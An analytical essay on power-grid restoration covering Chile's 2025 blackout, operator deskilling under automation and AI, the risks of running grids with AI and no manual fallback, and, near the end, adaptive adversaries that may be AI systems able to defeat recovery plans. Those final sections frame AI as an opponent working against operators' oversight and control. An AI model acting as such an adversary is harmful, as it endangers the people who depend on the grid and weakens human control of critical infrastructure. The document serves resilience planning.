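Chile's whole national grid collapsed at 3:16 p.m. on 25 February 2025, cutting off 11,066 MW of demand. The grid coordinator's *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025) traces the blackout to relays that wrongly opened a major line while its owner was trying to restore their communications. The blackout then exposed a separate weakness, because the SCADA of the main transmission company, Transelec, was out of action when the restart began, and Transelec was supposed to direct the restart in much of the country.

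Transelec's *Comunicaciones durante el evento ocurrido en el SEN el 25 de febrero* (2025), a letter to the coordinator, describes how the company's backups failed one after another. The batteries at its main control building could not keep SCADA running, and the generator did not start automatically. Staff started it by hand at 3:20 p.m. but could not fully restore the building's systems. They then tried the backup control centre, but a software problem stopped SCADA from restarting there, and they had to call the manufacturer in the United States. SCADA returned at 5:39 p.m., after being down for two hours and 23 minutes.

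The direct telephone lines depended on the same building. They came back intermittently and were not fully reliable until 5:55. Transelec used mobile and satellite phones in the meantime and maintains that it was always in contact with the coordinator and other companies. It also denies that losing SCADA delayed the restoration, since its crews at substations could operate them locally.

The coordinator blames the loss of SCADA and of contact with Transelec's control centre for much of the delay in carrying out the plan. According to its timings, Transelec received the order to prepare the grid in the northern area of Tarapacá at 3:44 but did not begin switching until 5:00. Near Santiago, Transelec reported at 4:37 that the necessary breakers were open, but the coordinator could not verify this until SCADA returned an hour later.

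Missing information continued to cause trouble. At 6:55 p.m. operators energised the Charrúa substation in the south without knowing the position of three breakers. The generator supplying it shut down, and the coordinator presumes that at least one of the breakers was closed and had connected more of the grid than planned. In another area, Transelec reported that it had waited for an instruction from the coordinator that never came.

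Transelec is right that the loss of SCADA cannot explain the whole outage. At the Rapel hydroelectric station, operators tried eight times after 6 p.m. to connect a generator and failed each time, although the surrounding grid was ready and SCADA was back. Black-start units elsewhere also shut down repeatedly. In the far northern area of Iquique, restoration began only at 6:23 the next morning because it depended on power from another area that was also restored late. The loss of SCADA probably delayed the early stage of restoration by an hour or more in several areas, and failures at power stations probably caused much of the remaining delay.

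### Whether the 2017 finding still holds

Chile's experience supports the companies' claim that crews can begin a restoration without SCADA. It is weak evidence on whether they could finish one, because Transelec had its system back in under two and a half hours. It also gives reason to doubt the backups the companies described. All eight had backup generators at their control centres, but so did Transelec. According to La Tercera's *Apagón 25F*, an audit by the consultancy Quanta Technology concluded that the required tests would have revealed the weaknesses in the building's power supply. TVR's *corte de luz* reports that Chile's electricity regulator fined two other companies, CGE Transmisión and Engie, for failing to maintain backup installations for their SCADA systems.

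*Electric Grid Blackstart* (O'Brien, Cassiadoro and colleagues, 2022) points out that the spread of small generators and batteries means restoration requires more coordination between the operators of transmission and distribution networks. Without SCADA, much of that coordination would have to happen by voice. If communications fail completely, companies have far fewer options. *Widespread Loss of Communications in Grid Systems* (Guttromson, Donnelly and Trudnowski, 2018) found that changes to the grid could preserve a moderate level of preparedness in that case, at extra cost.

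The companies' answer is therefore still believable for a company with enough trained crews, its own radio network and substations that can keep working after their batteries run out. It is unsafe to assume that an ordinary company has all three. Remote control has let companies leave many substations unstaffed, as in Poland, so crews often have to start by driving through a blacked-out city to reach them.

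Chile's coordinator responded by ordering Transelec to have staff operating 13 important substations locally within 30 minutes whenever SCADA is unavailable. Even with only one person on call per substation, 12-hour shifts would require 26 people a day. Covering all 60 substations in the earlier example would require 120, nearly all of them waiting for a failure that might not happen for years.

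## Keeping operators able to take over

A company can keep people on call for years in case its control system fails, but they may have lost the necessary skills by the time it does. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation causes much of this loss. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest, which are often rare and difficult. Automation also removes the routine work that kept people in practice for the hard cases. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

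### What operators can lose

Bainbridge's argument draws on earlier studies of industrial plants and aircraft. It covers four kinds of loss, each with its own remedy.

| What is lost | Example on a grid | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand skill | Station staff overcorrect a generator, and the frequency swings | Occasional practice at the controls |
| Diagnosis | An operator believes a faulty voltage reading | Frequent practice with unfamiliar faults |
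| Awareness of the system's current state | An operator takes over without knowing which lines are live | Time and information before acting |
| Trained people | A company cannot fill its switching crews | Training successors before people leave |

An experienced plant operator can move the output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Experienced operators who have only watched the automation for years may lose this skill, and will then find it hard to tell whether an odd response from the plant comes from a fault or from their own clumsy control.

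Diagnosis depends on knowledge that people remember only if they use it. Operators also need time to become aware of the current state of the process, so those in manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what it was doing. Over a longer period, the number of trained people also falls. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of 1983 relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

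Watching automation does little to prepare operators to take over from it. According to research that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so the operator may not see the problem until it is out of control.

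### What airline pilots retain and forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested hand-flying skill and diagnosis separately in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator while the researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use. A copilot carried out orders but gave no advice.

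The pilots' hand skills were mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, turned off. But when they flew an arrival that way, they strayed off course on only one of 48 assignments. They did worse with partial automation when they broke off a landing and climbed away, missing 12 of 32 speed assignments when they followed the flight director by hand and two of 32 without it.

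Navigation was much worse. All the pilots had once learned to navigate without the flight computer, but none still practised. Only one completed the test without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all could still operate the old radio equipment, but they made errors because they lost track of where the aircraft was and what came next.

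The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Consequence | Pilots who identified the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 12 left their assigned altitude | 13 |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 6 left their assigned heading | 9 |
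| Every airspeed reading was wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 came close to stalling | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed a problem, but many did not check it against a working instrument. Those who had practised puzzling faults in refresher training did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar faults.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, which fits the idea that cognitive skill fades when people stop following what the automation does. But the experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and nobody had tested these 16 pilots earlier in their careers, so the results show which skills were weak but only suggest why. If grid crews follow the same pattern, they will probably remember how to close a breaker but have more trouble deciding which one to close.

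### Taking over in the middle of a task

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the system is doing. In one laboratory experiment, an expert system handled a navigation task and then failed. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do next, and those who had kept more control before the failure lost less awareness.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a general version of this finding, called the "lumberjack effect" after the idea that taller trees fall further. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that more automation went with better performance while the automation worked (a rank correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse performance after it failed (−0.34). The harm seemed most likely once the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. By this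 account, a program that ranks the likely causes of a fault would leave a grid operator better prepared to take over than one that also decides which breakers to open.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested whether more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. They found no such trade-off among expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of the effect. Grid operators are also experts, so if the finding holds, laboratory evidence may overstate how badly they would perform when taking over.

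Bainbridge's remedy depends on how fast the failure develops. If it takes seconds, operators cannot respond in time, so the response has to be automatic. If a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. In a slower failure, a well-rehearsed first response can give operators time to think. The Spanish cascade of 2025 took less than 80 seconds, but the restoration took hours, so operators had time to work out the state of the grid again, provided that readings still reached them.

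### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known field evidence on AI and skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors use a camera to check the colon for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

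Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

But the doctors' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this increase might explain the result. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which could have shown whether they were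 hurrying.

The patients examined later were also slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences. The rate fell most at the two centres where it was initially highest, which could partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the average number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, and neither did the number of advanced ones.

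Doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. If AI caused the fall in detection, they probably searched less attentively, which is close to the researchers' explanation. Attention might recover faster than lost knowledge, but a lapse would still do harm when the automation failed.

Later evidence has not confirmed the result. A comparison of more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023, at a centre with AI in half its examination rooms, found no sign of deskilling. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the studies inconsistent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, found direct evidence of deskilling after exposure to medical AI only in the Polish study.

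### People who never acquire the skill

Evidence that AI can interfere with learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign who gets help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading. Those with AI help did better at first, but when the researchers took the help away, their performance dropped sharply and they gave up more easily. The help was brief and the researchers measured its effects soon afterwards, so the results cannot show how long the harm lasts.

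In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for more AI help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once they no longer had it. The second finding is weaker evidence because the people who asked may be the ones who found the puzzles hard.

The kind of help AI gives can affect how well people later perform without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises an experiment in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI improved students' practice scores but lowered their scores when they later worked without it. A tutor designed to guide the students' own work largely avoided this harm. The review also cites an experiment in which AI helped people immediately but had no detectable effect on their skill afterwards.

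The danger for infrastructure is that new staff learn the job only with the automation running. *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (Weinschenk, 2026), a report for the data-centre advisory company Uptime Institute, describes companies that use AI to train recruits quickly for specific tasks and leave complex problems to a few experts. The recruits may never learn how the whole site works. Managers also told Uptime of staff so intent on scanning QR codes that they overlooked visible fuel and coolant leaks. Weinschenk acknowledges that there is little direct research on skill loss in data centres.

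Retirements can reduce the number of skilled people even if nobody's ability fades. In an invented example, a grid company has 40 people who can switch substations by hand and needs 36 to fill nine two-person crews over two 12-hour shifts. If 5% leave each year and the company trains no successors, 34 remain after three years. Most of the experts are still there, but the company has two fewer than its restoration plan requires.

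### Grid operators and traders

Most of this evidence comes from pilots, doctors, students and laboratory volunteers, so applying it to grid restoration is an inference. The closest work on grids models operators instead of testing them. Stamber, Arguello and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Electric Grid Black Start Restoration Subject to Intentional Threats*, observe that people restore a grid under great stress and with incomplete information, yet earlier restoration models left out their decisions. The team, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, linked a program that proposes restoration steps to a simulation of the grid and a model of how an operator thinks. They tested the combined system on standard test networks, one with only nine nodes.

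Simulating an operator can help planners estimate how much time human decisions add to a restoration, but it cannot show how much real operators forget between exercises, because programmers set the simulated operator's loss of skill.

In North America, NERC requires the main grid control rooms to have certified operators, who must keep up their training to renew their certificates every three years. Grid companies must also train these operators in restoration every year. Field staff who would do unusual switching tasks during a restoration need only two hours of training every two calendar years, which is little for people who may have to work without a control room's help. A company can meet these requirements without practising for a loss of SCADA, and most companies in the 2017 FERC study had never practised for one.

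When a trading program fails, staff usually need to cancel its orders and disconnect it urgently, but they don't have to trade by hand at its speed. In the United States, people who design trading algorithms for brokers must pass an exam, but it tests their knowledge and can't show how they will act while losses mount. Knight Capital's staff took 45 minutes to stop their program in 2012 while they tried to diagnose an unfamiliar fault. CME's staff halted futures trading by hand in about a minute in March 2020, but they had only one simple step to carry out. Neither case shows whether anyone's skills had faded.

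### Rare blackouts, simulators and AI assistance

Operators never had much practice at black starts for automation to take away, because total blackouts of large grids are so rare that many operators will never experience one. This is a good objection to the claim that operators used to be ready and no longer are. But automation can still take away practice at the smaller tasks that make up a restoration, such as switching lines, judging voltage and coordinating by telephone, which people once did routinely. The Ukrainian crews of 2015 had practised some of these tasks during years of frequent outages.

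Simulators let people practise handling events that almost never happen. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, and that still pictures of a control panel could teach people to recognise some faults. People need a moving simulation to learn to recognise faults that show only as changes over time, and a highly realistic one to practise fast reactions.

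However, operators cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has imagined, and a simulator may be wrong about conditions its designers have never measured, as some Texas companies suspected of theirs. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies, arguing that it made little sense to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions ran out.

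AI could improve simulator training by inventing more varied faults and playing the crews who phone in readings. The mathematics experiment suggests that AI should guide trainees towards an answer without supplying it. AI could also help during a real restoration if it ran on equipment that still had power and received correct readings. But operators who had always trained with that help would be unprepared to work without it.

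A grid company might also reasonably accept some loss of skill in exchange for fewer failures, provided its staff could still restore power before batteries and fuel ran out. The company can find this out only by measuring how they perform without the automation.

### How often to practise, what to practise and how to measure it

Hand skills need thorough initial training and then occasional practice, while cognitive skills need frequent practice however well people first learned them. Casner and colleagues base this on a 1971 experiment that retested pilots after four months without flying. The pilots' hand skills had lasted, but their memory for procedures and ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. US rules reflect this difference, since a pilot can still fly by sight without passengers after almost two years without flying, but loses the right to fly by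 instruments after six months.

A yearly restoration course is twice as far apart as that six-month limit. It may be enough for operating equipment, but it is probably too infrequent for diagnosis. A company could choose a better interval by testing its own staff twice. If performance falls by a constant proportion each month, then

$$P(t) = P_0 e^{-kt}$$

where $P_0$ is the share of steps that people get right just after training, $t$ is the number of months since then and $k$ is the rate of forgetting. Suppose operators score 95% after training and 80% four months later. Then $k$ is about 0.043, and they would fall below 85% after about 2.6 months. After a year they would score only 57%. People often forget more slowly as time passes, so the one-year figure is probably too pessimistic, and the company should check it with a later test.

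Operators can get some of their practice during normal work. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. On a grid, crews could do some planned switching at the substation, and control-room staff could occasionally work out the state of the network from telephoned readings while SCADA kept running as a safeguard. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored sharing tasks between people and automation as a way to keep operators involved. Casner and colleagues suggest having pilots check the automation more actively, but question how long anyone can concentrate on a system that seldom fails.

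Exercises should focus on the skills that fade fastest. For example, operators could face two conflicting readings, or take over a half-finished restoration without knowing the positions of several breakers. The fault should change each time, because practicing with some confusing instrument readings did not help the pilots with new ones.

A useful test measures what people do without help. Nearly all of Casner's pilots noticed the faults, so a test of noticing alone would have missed most of the problem. Better measures for a grid operator would be the time taken to reach the right diagnosis, the number of unsafe switching orders and whether the operator checked a doubtful reading. The company should also record how difficult each exercise was and how busy the operator was, because the Polish result is hard to interpret without that information.

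Other fields already collect such data. The NRC, which regulates US nuclear power, gathers results from licensed operators' simulator training and from controlled experiments. Norway's endoscopy registry tracks the proportion of examinations in which doctors find a polyp of at least five millimetres, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Grid companies could go further by pooling their staff and randomly assigning them to refresher training every three, six or twelve months. Unannounced tests just before each refresher would show how much skill people lose over each interval.

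## Operating with AI and no manual mode

Even well-trained operators cannot take over a system that no longer works without its AI. In AI-only operation, AI controls the system and the company has no staffed, practised way to run it without the AI. A company could reach this point without choosing to, through a series of decisions that each save money.

### What AI controls in late 2026

AI can have three degrees of control over a grid or a market. It can give advice, which takes effect only if a person acts on it. Under supervised control, the AI acts while a person watches and can override it. Under autonomous control, it acts without anyone routinely watching.

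The uses of AI that grid operators describe for their control rooms are mostly advisory. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes programs that can give staff recommendations in real time. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), lists possible uses that include forecasting, planning equipment outages, assessing transformers and training operators, but writes that PJM is "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". PJM already uses HyperQ, a tool from Google's Tapestry project, but only to help check applications to connect new power stations. More advisory tools are likely, because Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Energy Department is funding AI that supports operators in real time.

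AI is closer to direct control in equipment outside the control room. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine security agencies from seven countries issued jointly, describes local controllers that run small trained models for jobs such as balancing load or keeping equipment in a known safe state. Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) reports a few early deployments of AI agents that make operating decisions at sites such as battery, solar and wind farms. It names no sites, and Dragos sells security monitoring for this kind of equipment, so the report is an early sign of a trend but doesn't show how large the trend is.

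In trading, supervised control is already normal, since programs place most orders without a person approving each one. It is less clear how many of these programs use AI. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey is two years old and also covers work such as customer service and fraud detection. In a Nasdaq order type that the SEC approved in 2023, AI autonomously controls a single setting, which is how long an order waits before it can trade.

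### How a manual mode disappears

In the earlier example, a grid company's nine crews had just enough time to visit its 60 substations before the batteries ran down at eight hours. Suppose the company installs an AI system to handle switching and voltage, and the system works well for years.

The crews rarely leave their depots, so the company cuts them from nine to six. Each crew now has ten substations to visit at 65 minutes each, which takes 10 hours 50 minutes. The company still has a manual fallback on paper, but the crews would now finish almost three hours after the batteries fail.

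Next, the hand-operated panels at some substations wear out. Because the AI doesn't use them, the company replaces them with cheaper touchscreens that work only when the substation's computer is running. If one of these substations is on the cranking path, extra crews could not get power past it without that computer.

The written procedures also go out of date. The AI works from a live model of the network, so nobody has a reason to correct the paper diagrams. Years later, a crew following the old instructions might reconnect a neighbourhood without knowing that it now has enough solar panels to destabilise a small islanded grid.

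Some equipment may also depend on a distant data centre. CISA notes that some industrial devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work. Since telephone and internet equipment has only a few hours of battery power, a long blackout could disable a plant's controls just when operators need the plant to restart the grid. Dragos also urges companies to ask what would happen if an AI supplier went bankrupt or a new owner withdrew its product.

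The hardest change to notice is in the settings. Suppose the AI adjusts 40 transformers with 17 positions each, and 30 reactors that are either on or off. The number of possible combinations is

$$17^{40} \times 2^{30} \approx 10^{58}$$

Operators need only a safe combination, and engineers can calculate several in advance. But the AI may let the company run its equipment so close to the limits that few combinations remain safe. Suppose a line can carry 1,000 MW and the AI, which corrects the flow every second, keeps it at 950 MW. Operators working from telephoned readings might have to stay below 700 MW to allow for delays and errors. If the AI fails, they must quickly move 250 MW to other lines or disconnect customers. The company could keep the line below 700 MW all the time, but it would lose much of the saving that justified the AI.

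Even an advisory system can end up making the decisions if the operator doesn't have time to check its recommendations. If it sends 300 in a 12-hour shift and a proper check takes ten minutes, the operator can check at most 72 and has to accept or reject the other 228 without a proper check.

Few trading firms could trade by hand at today's speeds, so their fallback is to stop. A firm that switches off its AI still holds whatever the AI bought, so it needs staff who can sell or hedge those positions. A halted market also needs buyers before it can reopen. If many market makers relied on one AI supplier and it failed, the reopening auction might attract too few bids, and the exchange would have to keep extending the pause.

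### The argument from speed

The main argument for AI control is that people are too slow to stop some failures. In July 2025, an islanded part of the Czech grid collapsed in less than a second. In April 2025, Spanish operators who switched shunt reactors by hand ran out of time. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for such failures if it has preset safety limits and a fallback.

AI could also prevent failures from starting. It might forecast demand more accurately, detect that a transformer is deteriorating, or check a switching plan against many more possible faults than a dispatcher could. In 2006 German dispatchers connected two busbars to reduce the current on a line, but this increased it instead. A quick calculation with correct data could have revealed the mistake. Grids are also gaining more small generators than people can control individually. If AI prevents more blackouts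 than it causes, a company that refuses to use it leaves its customers worse off.

Fast protection can come from systems much simpler than general AI, such as protective relays or the automatic reactor control that would have helped Spain. Engineers can test a relay across its whole range, and it works without a connection to anything else. CISA warns that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial control, and advises that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

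A company can combine AI control with fixed protection that doesn't rely on AI. Sharma and Pursiainen cite the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. For example, an AI system could choose a generator's output while a separate device rejects any setting outside a safe range. If the AI failed, the generator could keep running at its last safe setting.

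Fixed protection has also caused harm. Relays disconnected generators too early in 2006, in 2021 and probably in Spain, because each responded only to conditions at its own location. An AI system with data from the whole grid might coordinate the response better. That is a good reason to let AI help during a collapse, but not for giving up the manual fallback, because restoration takes hours and people have time to think.

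AI may also be less suited to restoration than to routine operation. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI struggles in crises with no close precedent in its training data, and total blackouts of large grids are rare. Developers could train an AI system on millions of simulated blackouts, which might give it far more experience than any operator has, but it would also learn the simulator's mistakes. If it had trained on the Texas simulations that assumed gas would keep flowing, it would have learned to rely on power stations that might have no fuel.

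### Fewer blackouts but more hours without power

AI control can make blackouts rarer and still leave customers without power for longer overall. The expected outage time per year is

$$E = f \times D$$

where $f$ is the number of blackouts per year and $D$ is their average length in hours. The numbers in this comparison are all invented.

A grid that people run has a blackout once every ten years, and each lasts 12 hours. With AI-only operation, blackouts happen once every 40 years. In four out of five of them, the AI still works and restores power in six hours. In the fifth, the AI itself has failed, and the company needs two weeks (336 hours) to repair or replace it because nobody can restart the grid without it. The average length is

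$$D = 0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 336 = 72 \text{ hours}$$

A third company uses the same AI but keeps its crews, hand-operated equipment and exercises. When the AI fails, its staff take 24 hours to restore power. This is twice as long as on the grid that people always run, because its staff get less practice.

| | Blackouts per year | Average length | Expected outage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in control | 0.1 | 12 hours | 1.2 hours |
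| AI-only operation | 0.025 | 72 hours | 1.8 hours |
| AI with a manual fallback | 0.025 | 9.6 hours | 0.24 hours |

AI-only operation has a quarter as many blackouts as the human-run grid, and most of them are half as long. Its expected outage time is still 50% higher because in rare cases the AI fails too. AI with a manual fallback has the lowest expected outage time by a wide margin, so the comparison supports using AI and paying to maintain the fallback.

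The ranking of the first two rows depends on the assumptions. AI-only operation would have the lower expected outage time if the company could replace its failed AI in less than nine days, or if the AI failed in fewer than about one in eight blackouts instead of the assumed one in five. Nobody has measured either number for a real grid, but there are reasons to expect slow recoveries. CISA lists longer recovery among the possible effects of AI whose decisions people cannot explain, and Dragos argues that AI makes it harder to find the cause of a failure, which operators need to know to restore service correctly.

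Expected hours also understate the harm of a long blackout. On the AI-only grid, about 1.3 of the 1.8 expected hours come after the third day of a blackout, when a site with three days of fuel would have run out. None of the expected hours on the grid that people run come that late.

The company could run for decades with an excellent record before discovering the problem, because the two-week blackout happens on average once every 200 years. If 100 similar grids used AI-only operation and failed independently, one of them would have such a blackout every two years on average. But if they all bought their AI from one supplier, a faulty update could black out many of them at once. France and Morocco shared power with Spain in 2025, but neighbouring grids that had also blacked out would have none to share.

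### Official guidance and binding rules

CISA and its partners address most of the ways in which a manual mode disappears. They recommend that companies:

- make sure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control
- set performance and safety thresholds at which non-AI systems take over
- plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system
- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved
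- ask suppliers whether their products can run without continuous access to the internet
- specify in contracts when the operator can switch AI features off.

A company can satisfy the first recommendation by reverting to conventional automation without keeping any manual control, and that automation may depend on the same damaged network. All of the guidance is also explicitly voluntary.

Gartner (2026), a consultancy, predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. It recommends a secure "kill-switch" or other override so that people keep ultimate control. The date is a guess, but the failure is plausible because a model could misclassify ordinary demand as instability and disconnect whole regions. An override would stop the model from doing more damage, but using it could itself cause a blackout on a grid with no other way to operate. A better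 aim is a grid that keeps operating safely when its AI fails, which the security researcher Saman Zonouz describes in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026).

Financial regulators worry more about many AI systems acting alike. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms' trading more correlated. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) adds that firms might take similar positions and react in the same way under stress, which would amplify a shock. Both are analyses and impose no duties on firms.

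The binding rules on trading mostly control one firm at a time. The SEC's market access rule requires US brokers to block orders beyond preset limits, and EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their orders at once. Both apply whether or not the program uses AI, but neither prevents correlated selling. If 200 firms with similar models each sold $20 million of E-mini futures, every firm could be within its own limit, yet the total would be $4 billion, about as much as the program that started the 2010 flash crash sold. A market-wide trading halt might still stop the fall in prices.

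New York's utilities will have to report on their AI use twice a year (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). In September 2026, the state's regulators launched an audit of AI at gas, water and electricity companies, citing the risk of "growing dependency" (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026).

Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the EU's AI Act allows fully automated operation but requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI, which includes safety components in electricity supply. Where relevant, this AI must have built-in limits that it cannot override. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI, and those for infrastructure now start in December 2027.

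| Measure | Main requirement | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from CISA and partners | A way to revert from AI to conventional automation or manual control | Nobody |
| New York's reporting order | Reports on AI use twice a year | Utilities in the state |
| EU AI Act | Human oversight of high-risk AI | Providers and users of such AI, from December 2027 for infrastructure |
| SEC market access rule | Limits that block excessive orders | US brokers with direct access to an exchange |
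| EU algorithmic trading rules | Ability to cancel all orders at once | Firms that trade by algorithm in the EU |

A company could report on its AI, supervise it and be able to switch it off, yet still lack the crews and equipment to operate without it. In North America, NERC could extend its existing rules on restoration plans and training to cover the loss of AI tools. The rule change would be small, but compliance would be expensive for companies that had already cut their crews.

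## Whether recovery built for accidents survives an adaptive AI adversary

A company that keeps its crews and hand-operated equipment can recover from an AI failure much as it would from a storm. It may not recover from an adaptive adversary, meaning a human or AI opponent that observes the defender's response and changes its actions to defeat that response. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 prepared obstacles to the recovery in advance, but no public account describes them changing course once crews were driving to the substations.

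Recovery plans for accidents make five assumptions, usually without stating them:

- The cause stops acting once it has done its damage.
- Faults are largely independent, so a backup will probably work when the main system fails.
- Instruments tell the truth.
- A restored part of the system stays restored.
- Nobody has studied the plan to find its weak points.

### How the assumptions hold up

The table judges how far each assumption holds when someone is trying to break it.

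| Assumption | Trading halt | Islanding | Black start | Switching by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cause stops acting | Partly: an exchange can cut off one firm, but the attacker may trade through another | Partly: an intruder may be inside both islands | No: a restart takes hours, which gives an intruder time to act | Mostly: local control shuts out remote commands |
| Faults are independent | No: every US exchange halts on the same index | No: many relays share a design | Partly: stations differ but may share a gas pipeline | Mostly: crews work separately but share telephones |
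| Instruments tell the truth | Mostly: many firms check the same prices | Partly: each relay acts on its own measurement alone | Partly: operators depend on readings from distant sites | Mostly: crews can read the meters themselves |
| The restored part stays restored | Partly: another halt can follow within minutes | Partly: a small island has little reserve | No: one disturbance can shut down a new island | Mostly, if the transmission grid is live |
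| Nobody has studied the plan | No: the rules are public | Partly: the load-shedding steps are public | Partly: few stations can black start, so the plan is easy to guess | Partly: some substations obviously come first |

An intruder may still be in the network after a blackout, whereas a storm passes, and the high voltage that brought down the Spanish grid in 2025 disappeared when the grid collapsed. Operators can shut the intruder out by disconnecting their control system, as the Ukrainian companies did, but they then lose their own remote controls. Spain's restart relied on thousands of remote switching operations. If Red Eléctrica had suspected an intruder, it would have had to choose between a fast restart with controls it couldn't trust and a much slower one without them.

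Accidents also rarely hit the worst combination of targets. There are 34,220 ways to choose three substations from 60. Suppose that losing any one of ten of these combinations would block the restart. An accident that disables three substations at random would hit one of the ten about once in 3,400 times, but an attacker who has identified them could choose one every time.

False readings are more dangerous than missing ones because operators may act on them. In Chile, operators energised a substation without knowing the position of three breakers, but they knew that this information was missing. Crews who read the meters on site can catch a false reading on the control-room screen, provided the meter doesn't take its figure from the same corrupted device. They also have to think to check. Many of the airline pilots in the simulator experiment noticed an odd reading but did not compare it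 with a working instrument.

Secrecy protects a grid better than it protects a market. Traders need to know the rules for halts, because the prospect of an unpredictable halt could frighten them into selling early. A grid company can keep its restoration plan confidential, but anyone with a map can find the hydroelectric stations and the main lines leading from them.

### The attacks on Kyiv and a Saudi plant

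Two attacks suggest that opponents have already thought about these weaknesses. The first cut off a transmission substation outside Kyiv on 17 December 2016. Williams, in *Hackers' methods feel familiar in Ukraine power grid cyberattack*, reports that part of the city lost power at 11:53 p.m. and had it back within 72 minutes. The 2015 outages had lasted up to six hours, so the 2016 attack looked milder.

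Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, later concluded that the blackout was only meant to be the first step. In *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*, he says the attackers were "trying to create conditions that would cause physical damage". SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* describes how they also deleted files to slow the recovery and tried to disable protective relays. Slowik thought staff hurrying to restore power by hand would have reconnected equipment without that protection. A surge could then have damaged the equipment, and the outage might have lasted for months.

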